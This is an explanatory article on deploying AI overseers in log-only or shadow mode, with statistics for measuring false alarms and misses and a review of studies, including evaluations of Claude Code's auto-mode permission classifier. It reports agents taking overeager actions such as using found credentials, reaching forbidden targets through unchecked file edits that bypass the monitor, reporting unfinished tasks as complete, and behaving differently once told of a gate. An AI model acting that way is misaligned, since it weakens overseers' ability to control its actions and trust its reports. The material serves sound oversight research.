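# Log-only deployment of AI overseers: what recorded decisions can show before an overseer is allowed to act

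## What is log-only mode for an AI overseer?

An AI overseer is a model that watches another automated system, judges its actions, and can usually block or change those it rejects. In log-only mode, the overseer runs without that power. It judges every action using live inputs and logs each verdict, but the watched system runs as if the overseer weren't there. Organisations use this mode to collect evidence before deciding whether to let an overseer act. It is also called shadow mode, silent mode or observe-only mode, and web developers, carmakers and hospitals used versions of it before people applied it to AI agents.

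An overseer watches the *acting policy*, the trained system whose actions take effect. The acting policy may be a control policy, a program trained to choose the next move from sensor readings, or an agent built on a large language model (LLM) that works by calling software tools. The overseer is often an LLM too, though some overseers are fixed rule engines. Engineers also call overseers governors, monitors or guardrails. An overseer is in *enforcing mode* once its verdicts take effect.

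In software, the difference between log-only and enforcing modes can be a single setting. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes an observer that checks a working LLM agent's output for fluent but false content. In "shadow" mode, the default, its verdicts appear only in a labelled section of a daily report. In "on" mode, they feed the system's quality scores and can page a human. The observer doesn't block anything by itself in either mode, so "enforcing" covers a range of powers, some of them mild.

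### One decision in a warehouse

Suppose a warehouse moves its goods with robots (the example and its numbers are invented). To route them, a trained policy reads the robots' positions, the shelf layout and the open orders, and picks the next move for one robot at a time. The operator has seen the policy send two robots into the same aisle from opposite ends, and adds a language model to oversee it, at first in log-only mode. The trial covers 1,000 episodes, or recorded runs. Each episode is a batch of orders that takes 50 routing decisions, so the full log holds 50,000 decisions.

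At decision 31 of one episode, the policy proposes sending robot 14 into aisle 6. The overseer receives the proposal and the policy's input, and returns a risk score between 0 and 1. Any score above 0.8 counts as an objection. This move scores 0.91 because robot 9 is already coming down the aisle. The log stores the input, the proposed move, the score, the verdict and the time. Robot 14 enters the aisle anyway, because its command does not wait for the overseer. The time stamps will show whether the verdict came in time to stop it. Shortly afterwards, the log records whether the robots squeezed past each other, jammed or collided, and decision 32 starts from their resulting positions.

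The objection to robot 14's move is a *proposed intervention*, a logged decision in which the overseer would have stopped or changed an action. If the move was acceptable, say because aisle 6 is wide enough for two robots, the objection was a *false alarm*. If the overseer had scored the move at 0.3 and the robots had collided, the log would contain a *miss*, a harmful action for which the overseer proposed no intervention.

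In enforcing mode, the overseer's actions would depend on the gate, the rule that turns its scores into consequences. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a framework for assessing changes to AI agents from their logs, describes two kinds. A *stopping gate* ends the episode when the overseer objects. In the warehouse, the batch would halt at decision 31, perhaps for a person to finish, and the policy would not make the last 19 decisions. A *retry gate* blocks the move and lets the policy try something else, so robot 14 might wait or go round by aisle 7, and the episode would continue. Log-only mode corresponds to what the paper calls a pass-all gate, which runs every action whatever its score.

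Because the log keeps the scores, the operator can test rules that were never in force. *Replay* means applying a new rule to recorded episodes to find the first point where it would have departed from what happened. With a threshold of 0.7 instead of 0.8, the first objection in this episode might come at decision 12.

A further quantity concerns the effect of stepping in, which is a separate matter from whether the objection was right. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, define the *intervention advantage* at a given point as

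τ(h) = Q_intervene(h) − Q_continue(h),

where h is the episode so far and each Q is the expected outcome from there on, with costs included. If holding robot 14 back leads on average to 46 orders leaving on time, and letting it go leads to 44, the advantage is two orders. It can be negative even when the overseer has correctly seen trouble coming, for instance if the only available intervention is to halt the whole batch. An ordinary log contains the outcome of the action taken and nothing about the alternative, as Zhang and colleagues point out.

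*Promotion* is the decision to move the overseer from log-only to enforcing mode, for all actions or only some. The warehouse operator might promote it for aisle entries and keep it in log-only mode for everything else.

Some existing systems pair models this way and let the overseer act. Pang, Wang and Li (2024), in *Large Language Model guided Deep Reinforcement Learning for Decision Making*, had an LLM replace a driving policy's catastrophic actions during training. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Going in Circles*, used a router that detects loops and a fast decision model named Jev, which scores the available actions without writing out any reasoning. When Jev proposes an action it has already taken twice in the same observed state, an LLM takes over for at most two actions before returning control. In one simulated household task, Jev kept opening, closing and examining a microwave.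 The router intercepted its third proposal to examine it, the LLM opened the door and took out the tomato that needed cooling, and Jev finished the task at step 34. Without the router, Jev reached the 100-step limit before finishing. A log-only version of this router would have recorded the third proposal as a loop and let Jev examine the microwave again, so the successful ending would not appear in its log.

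### What it is not

Like log-only mode, offline testing produces verdicts that have no effect, but it uses old data. The warehouse operator could run the overseer over last year's records in an afternoon, but somebody selected and cleaned those records, often with knowledge that was not available at the time. *DEPLOYR* (2023), which describes a framework for running machine-learning models inside electronic medical records, gives the example of a test set whose exclusion criteria were observable only after the model would have had to answer. Log-only mode uses live data that nobody has filtered in this way, and it also shows whether the data feeds work.

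Advice differs from logging because it has an effect, through the person who receives it. If a shift supervisor sees the overseer's objections on a screen and can halt a robot, the outcomes in the log are partly the supervisor's doing. Medical researchers draw this line strictly. *The silent trial* (Kwong and colleagues, 2022) defines a silent trial as running the model on patients in real time while clinicians cannot see its predictions. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* (2026), a review, also puts showing the output to clinicians in a later, interventional stage. Software practice is looser. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a company gateway for language-model traffic where new usage limits run in shadow mode and block nothing, but users can see how much of their allowance they have used. Some may well cut back,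 and the log would then no longer show how they behave without the limit.

In a limited live trial, the overseer runs in enforcing mode, so it can act, but only on a small scale, such as on ten robots or in one aisle. The trial can show what interventions lead to, but the wrong ones may do damage.

Ordinary activity logging records what the acting policy did and contains no verdicts. An analyst can add verdicts afterwards, which *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) treats as a separate "retrospective" deployment mode, in contrast to a "prospective" mode that checks each proposed action before it runs. If an outside agent service exposes its logs but gives customers no way to intercept an action, they can only check actions retrospectively. Log-only mode, as in the warehouse, combines features of both. The overseer judges each action from what was known before it ran, as it would if it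 could block the action, but blocking is switched off.

The acting policy should also have no sign that the overseer is there. A warehouse policy that reads only positions and orders meets this condition automatically, but a language-model agent that finds a note about monitoring in its instructions may behave differently. *Mind the GAP* (2026), a study of tool calls by LLM agents, compared unmonitored runs with runs in an "observe" mode that logged violations and an "enforce" mode that blocked them. In observe mode, the agent's instructions, tool descriptions and tool responses were identical to those in the unmonitored runs.

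### Why run an overseer that cannot act

The main reason for log-only mode is that an overseer can do harm when it acts. Each false alarm in enforcing mode interrupts a run that was going well, and even a well-founded objection can make matters worse if the agent handles interruption badly. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model as a critic to predict whether an agent's run would fail. Its AUROC was 0.94, meaning that it gave a randomly chosen failing run a higher predicted risk of failure than a randomly chosen successful one 94% of the time. They then let the critic intervene, either by undoing the agent's last action so that the agent could retry or by adding a warning. On a set of multi-step questions, an agent built on the model MiniMax-M2.1 succeeded 64% of the time by itself and no more than 38.5% of the time under any version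 of the critic. The same critic lowered the success rate of an agent built on another model, GLM-4.7, by between zero and about four percentage points. An operator could not have predicted the larger loss from the critic's accuracy alone.

Live inputs also differ from test inputs. According to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* (2026), development data may fail to capture the mix of cases, variation in how staff acquire the data, and the surrounding workflow. The resulting gap in performance can be large. Kwong and colleagues tested a model for detecting blocked kidneys in infants, and its AUC (the same measure as AUROC) fell from 0.90 to 0.50, no better than a coin toss, when it was first run on live patients. Clinicians were not acting on its output at that point.

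The acting policy can still harm people during a log-only period, because the overseer cannot intervene. If the overseer logs a correct warning about a collision in aisle 6, the robots still collide. The case for a log-only period is therefore strongest when the acting policy is already tolerable without an overseer. If it isn't, leaving the policy in charge while collecting logs is hard to defend, and it may be better to keep it out of service.

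### From observing to enforcing

In several designs, log-only operation is one step in a sequence. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) sets out the steps most explicitly. Its overseer is a rule engine for company AI agents that answers each proposed action with allow, review (send it to a person) or deny. The paper recommends introducing the overseer in four stages.

1. Observe: the system puts actions into a standard format and logs them, and blocks nothing.
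2. Shadow: the engine computes a decision on each action, and reviewers examine the cases where it disagrees with existing practice.
3. Selective enforcement: narrow allow and deny rules take effect for well-understood kinds of action, while ambiguous kinds still go to a person.
4. Broad enforcement: coverage grows, but only once the organisation understands how decisions change, how much work reaches the reviewers and how it will handle incidents.

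The observe stage is ordinary activity logging, and log-only mode begins with the shadow stage. The warehouse operator would first put every robot command into one format, then switch on the overseer's verdicts and review its objections to moves that the site has always permitted. Some objections would expose gaps in the overseer's instructions, and others might expose bad habits at the site. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues advise keeping the same log format throughout so that shadow-stage records can be compared with later ones. They also warn that reviewers' time limits the scheme, since a team that receives too many cases may start approving them mechanically or bypass the gate.

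The four-stage sequence is a sensible recommendation, but the experiments did not test it. They ran the rule engine on synthetic cases and constructed legal scenarios, and did not follow an organisation through the stages.

Moving from shadow to enforcement is also a bigger step than it looks in a list. *ZeroGate* (2026), a design for controlling what AI agents may do, states that an enforcing gate has to cover every route by which an action can take effect, including retries, background processes and alternative credentials. A log-only overseer can miss a route without anyone noticing. If the warehouse robots also accept commands from a maintenance console, the log may look complete while some moves never pass the overseer. *ZeroGate* therefore calls for a test of the whole deployment at this step.

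### Older forms and other names

The closest precedent for log-only mode is in web security. A website can send browsers a Content Security Policy, which lists the scripts and other resources its pages may load. A list that is too strict breaks the site's own pages. W3C's *Content Security Policy Level 3* (2016), a draft from the web's main standards body, gives each policy a "disposition" of either "enforce" or "report". A browser that receives a report-only policy checks the page against it and reports violations without blocking them. The draft intends developers to start with their best guess at a policy, watch the reports, and enforce the policy once they have gained confidence in it, a process that would also suit an AI overseer.

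Carmakers took up the idea for driving software. In October 2016, *Tesla to build self-driving tech into all cars* (Chapman, 2016) reported that Tesla would run its new software in "shadow mode" while humans drove, to collect data on when it might have avoided or caused an accident. In a letter quoted by the trade publication Electrek, Tesla told California that it had tested no autonomous vehicles on the state's public roads in 2018, but that hundreds of thousands of customers' cars were running the technology in shadow mode. *Silent Testing for Safety Validation of Automated Driving in Field Operation* (Wang, 2021) describes an academic version, in which a virtual automated car receives the real car's sensor readings but has no connection to its steering or brakes. The real car may be driven by a human or an earlier automated system. If the virtual car would have braked and the real one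 did not, the sensors keep reporting from the real car's position, a problem for any such arrangement. Part of Wang's answer was to translate the readings into the virtual car's coordinates and to set a lifetime for each virtual car.

In Tesla's and Wang's cars, the learned system runs in shadow mode as a possible replacement for the driver, whereas in the warehouse the learned system is in charge and the system in shadow mode judges it. Gassert and Althoff (2024), in *Stepping Out of the Shadows*, applied the driving arrangement to reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards. A conventional controller runs the machine while the learning agent trains alongside it and estimates, in each state, which of the two would earn more reward. In one version, the agent's action runs whenever its estimated value is higher than that of the controller's action. They tested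 the method on a simulated task of reaching a goal in a square field, with a controller that heads straight for the goal and gets stuck behind obstacles. Their "shadow mode" is a training method that gradually gives the agent control, so the agent's choices do take effect during training.

The vocabulary is also unsettled in medicine, where "silent trial", "silent evaluation" and "shadow mode" are all used. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026), a review of research on deployed clinical AI, cites a survey by Tikhomirov and colleagues that found wide variation in what researchers call such trials and how they report them, and no formal guidance on running one. The meaning of "observe" also varies in the literature on AI agents: in *Mind the GAP* it includes a verdict on every tool call, while in the VeriWeave sequence it comes before any verdicts.

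## What can the log measure directly, and how precisely?

An operator can learn a lot from a log-only record without guessing what would have happened if the overseer had intervened. The log shows how often the overseer objected, how long it took to reach each verdict and how many times it failed to answer. The operator can also measure its consistency by running recorded inputs through it again. Measuring false alarms and misses requires someone to judge whether the actions were acceptable, which is the hardest part.

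### Objections, delays and failures to answer

In the warehouse trial, the overseer objected to 400 of the 50,000 decisions, or 0.8%. The count is mainly useful for planning, since it is the number of cases a reviewer would face. An enforcing overseer might have acted fewer times, because a stopping gate fires at most once per episode. If the 400 objections fell in 90 of the 1,000 episodes, it would have halted 90 batches.

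The operator can use the time stamps to work out what share of verdicts came in time, by comparing each delay with the time available for that decision. The average delay can be short even when some verdicts are late. If the overseer slows down when the warehouse is busy, its late verdicts will come when robots are most likely to meet.

Failures to answer are easy to overlook in log-only mode, because nothing happens when the overseer times out or returns an unreadable reply. An enforcing gate has to handle these cases. If the overseer had failed to answer on 1% of decisions, a gate that blocks whenever it has no verdict would have refused 500 moves for that reason alone, more than the overseer's 400 objections. A gate that lets unanswered moves through would miss any harmful ones among them.

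To measure consistency, the operator picks a few hundred recorded inputs, submits each one several times and counts how often the verdict changes. Some variation is likely if the overseer is a language model. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on a standard set of programming tasks. The score from a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness from a model's choice of words. Small early differences grew into different strategies. An overseer that returns one short verdict gives such differences less chance to grow, so its results may well vary less, but the operator has to check.

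*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends summarizing such repeated trials with the intraclass correlation coefficient. This is the share of the total variation in results that comes from differences between tasks rather than between repeated trials of the same task. An overseer that always gave the same answer to the same input would score 1. The coefficient also depends on the mix of tasks, so the share of inputs whose verdicts change between trials is worth reporting too.

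Inconsistent verdicts are a practical problem when an agent can resubmit a rejected action. If the overseer rejects a harmful action 90% of the time and each verdict is independent, the action has a 41% chance of being approved at least once in five attempts.

### Agreement with the acting policy

The overseer raised no objection to 49,600 decisions, so it agreed with the policy 99.2% of the time. An overseer that never objected would score 100%. Agreement would also be high if both systems shared a blind spot. For example, if neither has data about a spill in aisle 3, the policy sends a robot through it and the overseer approves.

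The disagreements are more useful. Reviewers read all 400 objections and find 60 justified. Those 60 are mistakes by the acting policy, and they show where it is weak. If 45 of them involve robots entering an aisle from opposite ends, the operator could retrain the policy or add a fixed rule allowing only one robot in a narrow aisle at a time, and might then need an overseer less.

The other 340 objections point to faults in the overseer. Suppose 200 of them concern aisle 6, which is wide enough for two robots, and the overseer's instructions don't mention this. Adding that fact could remove all 200 false alarms and leave 200 objections, 60 of them justified. The operator would still have to confirm the improvement on new episodes, because the correction came from studying the old ones.

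### How many objections were right

*Precision* is the share of objections that are justified, here 60 out of 400, or 15%. Because the reviewers read every objection, 15% is the precision in this log, apart from any errors of their own. As a forecast for similar episodes it is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 19%. (Such an interval comes from a method that, over many repetitions, captures the true value about 95% of the time.)

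This review is easier in log-only mode because every action went ahead, so the reviewers can see how the moves turned out. An enforcing overseer would have blocked moves and removed that evidence. Outcomes don't settle every case, because a bad move can end well by luck, as when two robots just squeeze past each other. The reviewers need a written rule for what counts as harmful, preferably agreed before anyone opens the log, and they should not see the overseer's verdict while they judge.

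The phrase "false alarm rate" can mean either the share of objections that were false alarms or the share of acceptable actions that drew an objection. In the warehouse, the first was 85% and the second was about 0.7%. Developers often publish the second figure, which looks much better when nearly all actions are acceptable.

### Why misses need a separate sample

Reviewing the 400 objections cannot show how many harmful actions the overseer missed. Two warehouses could have identical objections, 60 of them justified, while the remaining 49,600 decisions include no harmful moves at the first warehouse and 1,000 at the second. Precision would be 15% at both, but *recall*, the share of harmful actions to which the overseer objected, would be 100% at the first and under 6% at the second. Incident reports provide only part of the missing information, since they cover only the harm that somebody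 noticed.

The remedy is to review a random sample of decisions that drew no objection. The warehouse reviewers take 2,000 of the 49,600 and find two harmful moves. That 0.1% rate implies about 50 misses in the whole log, so the estimated recall is 60 out of 110, or 55%.

| | Harmful | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer objected | 60 | 340 | 400 |
| Overseer did not object | about 50 | about 49,550 | 49,600 |
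| Total | about 110 | about 49,890 | 50,000 |

The table also shows why overall accuracy is a poor measure when harm is rare. The overseer gave the right verdict on about 99.2% of decisions, but an overseer that never objected would have been right on 99.8%.

An estimate based on two harmful moves in a sample of 2,000 is imprecise. The exact (Clopper-Pearson) 95% interval for the rate runs from about 0.012% to 0.36%. The lower end is the rate at which a sample of this size would contain two or more harmful moves only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which it would contain two or fewer only 2.5% of the time. Across 49,600 decisions, these rates correspond to roughly 6 to 179 misses, so recall could be anywhere from about 25% (60 out of 239) to 91% (60 out of 66).

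The more familiar formula, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, would give between −19 and 118 misses. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue against using it for language-model evaluations with fewer than a few hundred cases. In their simulations with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. When a model gets every question right or every question wrong, the interval has zero width. They prefer Wilson's interval or a Bayesian one, and regard the exact interval as wider than necessary. Wilson's method would put the warehouse misses between about 14 and 180, a higher lower end than the exact interval's and nearly the same upper end.

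*National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions* (Parker, Talih and Malec, 2017) requires the US statistical agency to suppress any percentage whose 95% interval is 30 points wide or more. The interval on the warehouse's 55% recall is 66 points wide.

Reviewing more decisions narrows the interval slowly. If the operator reviewed five times as many unflagged decisions (10,000) and found harmful ones at the same rate as before (ten in total), recall would lie between about 40% and 72%, an interval half as wide.

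Low-scoring decisions need a large review sample of their own, because the most worrying misses are those the overseer scored as safe. Reviewing only decisions scored just below the threshold would save effort but overlook these misses. Suppose 1,600 of the unflagged decisions scored between 0.5 and 0.8, and the team uses 1,600 of its 2,000 reviews to check them all. It then knows the number of misses in that band, but it has only 400 reviews left for the other 48,000 decisions. Even if none of those 400 is harmful, as many as 360 misses could remain among the 48,000.

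### What a clean sample is worth

The 360 comes from a shortcut that statisticians call the *rule of three*. If the true rate of harm is p and the n reviewed decisions are independent, the probability that none of them is harmful is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Any higher rate of harm would have produced at least one case more than 95% of the time. (This is a one-sided bound. The two-sided interval used above leaves 2.5% at each end, and with no events its upper limit is about 3.7/n.)

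If the warehouse reviewers had found no misses in their 2,000 decisions, the upper bound would be 0.15%, or about 74 misses in the whole log. Recall could still be as low as 45%, so even a clean sample of that size would not show that the overseer catches half of the harmful moves.

Drug safety researchers use the same rule. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes its use for side effects that never appeared in a trial, including within subgroups such as an age band. The bound rises as the group shrinks. If the operator wants to promote the overseer for aisle entries only, and 200 of the 2,000 sampled decisions were aisle entries, finding no harmful decisions among those 200 bounds the harmful rate at 1.5%, ten times the bound for the full sample.

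*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* lists two questions to ask of any report that no harm occurred: how many patients were studied and for how long, and how thorough the methods of detection were. The rule of three accounts for the number of patients but assumes perfect detection. If reviewers spot only 65% of harmful moves, 2,000 reviews are equivalent to 1,300, and the upper bound on misses rises from 74 to about 114.

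That 65% is the average from a medical study, *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating*, in which 30 reviewers judged whether care had harmed patients. Using a statistical model, the study estimated that individual reviewers recognised between 6% and 93% of the true adverse events and correctly cleared between 50% and 98% of the other cases (82% on average).

When harm is rare, wrongly calling an acceptable action harmful is a more serious error than missing a harmful one. A warehouse reviewer who makes this error once in 1,000 decisions will, on average, report two harmful moves in a sample of 2,000 that contains none, which is the same number reported in the actual sample. The operator should therefore have several people judge each suspected miss independently, which takes little work because there are so few. In the medical study, if at least 14 of the 30 reviewers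 called a case an adverse event, the probability that it was one was above 99%. But nearly half of the cases in that study were adverse events, so a rarer kind of harm would require stronger agreement.

### Decisions from the same episode

The rule of three and the exact interval both assume independent observations, but decisions from one warehouse episode share the same orders and robots, and a jam that makes decision 31 dangerous has probably not cleared by decision 32. The standard measure of this resemblance is the intracluster correlation (ρ), the share of the total variance that lies between clusters, which here are episodes. When ρ is 0, two decisions from one episode are no more alike than any other two, and when ρ is 1, all the decisions in an episode are the same for the purpose of the measurement. This is the same statistic as the consistency coefficient, but here a high value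 is a drawback because each extra decision from an episode adds little information.

Killip, Mahfoud and Pearce (2004), in *What Is an Intracluster Correlation Coefficient?*, give the correction for n observations in clusters of equal size m:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For the warehouse, with 50 decisions per episode and ρ = 0.1, the divisor is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9, so the 50,000 decisions give about as much information as 8,500 independent ones. As a forecast of future traffic, the overseer's 0.8% objection rate has an interval of about 0.6% to 1.0%. Ignoring the clustering would narrow the interval to about 0.72% to 0.88%.

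Even a small correlation within clusters can matter when the clusters are large. Killip and colleagues describe a study in which four physicians each recruited 32 patients. With ρ at only 0.017, the 128 patients gave as much information as 84 independent ones, and the chance of detecting the target effect fell from 80% to 61%. Restoring the 80% takes fewer patients if clusters are added rather than enlarged. Sixteen physicians with ten patients each would have been enough, whereas four physicians would have needed almost 80 patients each. For a log-only trial, this favours many short episodes on different days and sites over a few long ones.

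The operator has to estimate ρ from the log separately for each quantity. Littenberg and MacLean (2006), in *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices*, calculated it for 112 variables across 73 medical practices. The median was 0.0185, and the values ranged from 0 to 0.288. The highest was for whether patients had received a kidney test on time, which depended heavily on the practice. The warehouse log would give about as much precision as 26,000 independent decisions at the median value, and about as much as 3,300 at the highest.

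The effect of clustering on the search for misses depends on how reviewers draw their sample. If they draw 2,000 decisions at random from all the unflagged ones, they can estimate the number of misses in this particular log without correcting for clustering. They may find it easier to read whole episodes, since each decision makes more sense in context. Forty complete episodes also contain 2,000 decisions, but at ρ = 0.1 they provide only as much information as about 340 independent decisions. Taking two decisions from each of the 1,000 episodes would provide the equivalent of about 1,800, even for a forecast about future episodes.

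An analyst can calculate the exact interval using the effective sample size in place of n. The National Center for Health Statistics uses a version of this method for its surveys, and reports that it works well for proportions near 0 or 1 and is generally conservative. When there are no events, the data give no estimate of the effective size. Under the standards that Parker and colleagues set out, the agency then uses the plain sample size and sends the result to a statistical reviewer. The warehouse could be more cautious by counting episodes instead. If reviewers had checked every decision in all 1,000 episodes and found no harm, the rule of three would put the share of episodes containing a harmful decision below 0.3%, without any assumption about ρ.

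### The March 2026 evaluation of Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) gives error rates for an overseer of Claude Code, the company's widely used coding agent. By default, Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. In auto mode, a classifier built on a language model takes over most of these approvals. It reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools return. A fast filter first decides whether to allow or block each call, with instructions to err towards blocking. A second stage then reasons about the calls the filter flags and can clear them.

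The evaluation scored recorded and synthetic actions rather than a live log-only run, so it did not measure how often verdicts arrive late or not at all in service. The intervals in the last column below are calculated from the published rates by the exact method, which treats every action as independent.

| Actions scored | Error measured | Fast filter alone | Both stages | 95% interval, both stages |
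|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% | about 0.3% to 0.5% |
| 52 real "overeager" actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% | about 8% to 30% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% | about 4% to 7% |

An overeager action is one meant to help that goes beyond what the user authorised, for instance by using a credential the agent happened to find. The 17% is nine misses among the 52. Anthropic calls it "the honest number" of the evaluation, and it is also by far the least precise. The true rate for such cases could be anywhere from about half of 17% to nearly double it.

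The interval doesn't include the uncertainty from how the 52 were selected. Anthropic drew them from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set excludes dangerous actions that an employee approved and nobody questioned later. There may be many of those, since users accept 93% of permission prompts, according to the same article. Actions that people miss may also be harder for a classifier to catch, in which case 17% is too low, but the evaluation can't settle this. Randomly sampling the calls that the classifier allowed would have avoided the problem, but someone would have had to read a great many harmless ones.

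Anthropic also used the overeager set while designing the classifier. It tuned the fast filter to miss fewer of these cases than the second stage does, and it chose between versions of the classifier's input partly by how well the classifier did on these cases. Scores on cases that guided the design tend to overstate performance. As with the warehouse operator's aisle 6, the solution is to test on a fresh set of cases.

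Because the 0.4% is a share of benign actions, it does not show what share of blocks were justified. That also depends on how common dangerous actions are, which the article does not report. If one call in 1,000 were overeager and the classifier caught 83% of those, only about 17% of its blocks would be justified. At one call in 100, the figure would be about 68%. The article also does not explain how the company determined which calls were benign.

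The synthetic set gives the most precise estimate of misses, but for a different population. Its cases are deliberate attempts to send data out, many of them disguised, so the 5.7% miss rate is weak evidence of how often the classifier would miss an agent that deletes too many branches while tidying up. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which compares the classifier with human approval, warns against treating the miss rate on a later set of synthetic attacks as the rate on real traffic.

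An independent test shows how much the choice of cases matters. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 routine requests, such as cancelling old computing jobs, and made many of them vague about which items the user meant. A fixed rule defined the authorised targets for each request. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, of which 142 were unsafe. Claude Code's auto mode let 115 of these through, a miss rate of 81%. The interval is 74% to 87% after correcting for the clustering of actions within requests.

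Sampling error cannot explain the gap between miss rates of 17% and 81%, because the intervals are far apart. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap to the workload, and describe their benchmark as a stress test that deliberately places permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Their labels came mostly from a language model, and a human annotator agreed with it on 44 of 50 sampled actions. Reversing the six disputed labels would have changed the miss rate by less than 1.5 points. The classifier caught only 19% of the unsafe actions, but its precision was 55%, far higher than in the warehouse. More than half of the attempted actions were unsafe, so a block had a good chance of being right.

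Part of the 81% came from actions that the classifier never examined. Auto mode allows edits to files inside the project without a check, on the grounds that developers can review them through version control. When the agent could not find the expected command, it often edited the file that listed the jobs or stored objects, which had the same effect. Of the 253 actions, 93 were file edits of this kind, and 51 of those were unsafe. The classifier missed 70% of the unsafe actions among the 160 it did examine.

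In a log-only trial, a random sample of the overseer's unflagged decisions cannot include actions that bypass the overseer, such as robot moves ordered from a warehouse's maintenance console. To estimate misses for the whole system, the operator needs to sample from a record of actions that comes from another source, such as the robots' controllers.

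## Can the log show what would have happened if the overseer had acted?

The log from a log-only period contains no interventions, so it can only partly show what would have happened if the overseer had acted. How much it can show depends on the gate. If a stopping gate would have ended an episode, the log shows everything up to that point, and the operator only has to decide how to count an unfinished episode. If a retry gate would have refused an action, the log doesn't show what the acting policy would have done next. Zhao and colleagues, who describe the two gates in their paper, worked out what a log can establish for each and then compared the results with live gates.

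### A four-step example

Zhao and colleagues begin with an invented episode of four tool calls. The overseer scores them 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30 for risk, and all four run. The operator is considering a gate that objects to any score above 0.94. Replay shows that this gate would have passed the first two calls and objected to the third, but it leaves three questions open.

The log contains no stopped episodes, so if the gate ends an episode, evaluators have to decide how to score it. Zhao and colleagues count it as a failed task, include any harm and expense from before the stop, and add no harm after it.

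Whether a stop would have prevented harm depends on when the harm occurred. A stop at the third call would have prevented damage done by the fourth call, but not damage done by the second. A log that records only "harm occurred" for the whole episode looks the same in both cases.

If the gate refuses the call and lets the agent retry, the agent may respond to the refusal by giving up, finding a permitted way to do the job, or attempting the same violation in another form. The log has no examples of these responses.

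### Agree, stop or continue

To replay a gate, an analyst looks in each logged episode for its *first deviation* from what happened. Every episode then belongs to one of three cases:

- *Agree*: the gate never deviates, and the analyst reads the outcome from the log.
- *Stop*: the gate would have ended the episode, and the outcome is whatever value the operator has declared for an episode stopped at that point.
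- *Continue*: the gate would have changed something and the episode would have gone on, so the outcome has to come from other evidence.

For the probability of harm, the cases add up as follows:

P_new(harm) = P_old(agree and harm) + E_old[b(h) · 1(stop)] + P_new(continue and harm)

P_old refers to the logged system, in which every action ran, and P_new to the same system with the gate in force. E_old is an average over logged episodes. The factor 1(stop) equals 1 if the gate would have stopped the episode and 0 otherwise. The episode up to the stop is h, and b(h) is the declared probability that such an episode counts as harmful. Under the valuation above, b(h) is 1 if harm came before the stop and 0 otherwise. Only the last term depends on evidence from outside the log and the declared value.

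In the warehouse trial, the overseer objected at least once in 90 of the 1,000 episodes. Suppose reviewers label every move and find harm in 30 of the 910 episodes without an objection, and harm before the first objection in 10 of the other 90. With a stopping gate, 40 episodes would have been harmful, or 4%. With a retry gate, the same 40 would have been harmful, plus an unknown number of the 80 episodes that were still free of harm at the first objection, so the harm rate would have been between 4% and 12%.

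The agreement term follows from the fact that an episode's probability is the product of the probabilities of the starting state, each proposal given what the agent has read, each tool's response, each score, and each consequence given the scores. Installing a gate changes only the last of these, the rule that turns scores into consequences. As long as the old and new rules give the same output, the product is the same. An episode without a deviation is therefore exactly as likely with the gate as without it, and so is the part of any other episode before its first deviation.

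This argument depends on two assumptions that the log cannot confirm. *Invariance* means that installing the gate changes nothing else, such as the model, tools, users or sampling. *No anticipation* means that nothing in the system reacts to the gate before the gate acts. Telling the agent about the gate breaks the second assumption. When Zhao and colleagues did this, the gate stopped more episodes than replay had predicted.

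Invariance is easy to break by accident. A supplier may update a model without changing its name. The gate's own delay can also break it. In the warehouse, an enforcing gate would hold every command until a verdict arrived, including the commands it then approved. If the wait is long enough to change how robots meet, even the 910 agreeing episodes could turn out differently.

The logged system should also be at least as permissive as the gate under study. Log-only mode meets this condition because every action runs. If a strict gate was in force during logging, the log lacks the results of the actions the gate blocked, so a proposal to loosen that gate falls into the continue case.

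### Replaying a stopping gate

An analyst can test a stopping gate on recorded sessions without running the agent again, because nothing happens after a stop. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), a study of whether LLM agents report their progress accurately, compared two gates without new model calls by cutting recorded sessions at the first point where each gate would have ended them. The first gate relied on markers that the agent was supposed to write. Of 336 sessions, it ended 114 correctly, 62 because a marker was missing, and 8 because the agent had reported an unfinished task as complete. The second gate, controlled by the surrounding software, ended 164 correctly and avoided both kinds of failure by design.

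Zhao and colleagues compared such replays with live stopping gates. In their main setting, an agent works on coding tasks through a command line in a sandbox. Harm there means executing a command that uses the network, changes files outside two working folders, is destructive outside those folders, or raises the agent's own privileges. Replaying 1,000 logged episodes predicted harm in 3.9% of episodes, and harm occurred in 3.0% of 1,000 live episodes with the gate. With a stronger agent, the prediction was about 23% and the live result about 22.5%. In a simulated airline office, where an agent changes bookings under written rules, the prediction was 46.3% and the live result 46.2%.

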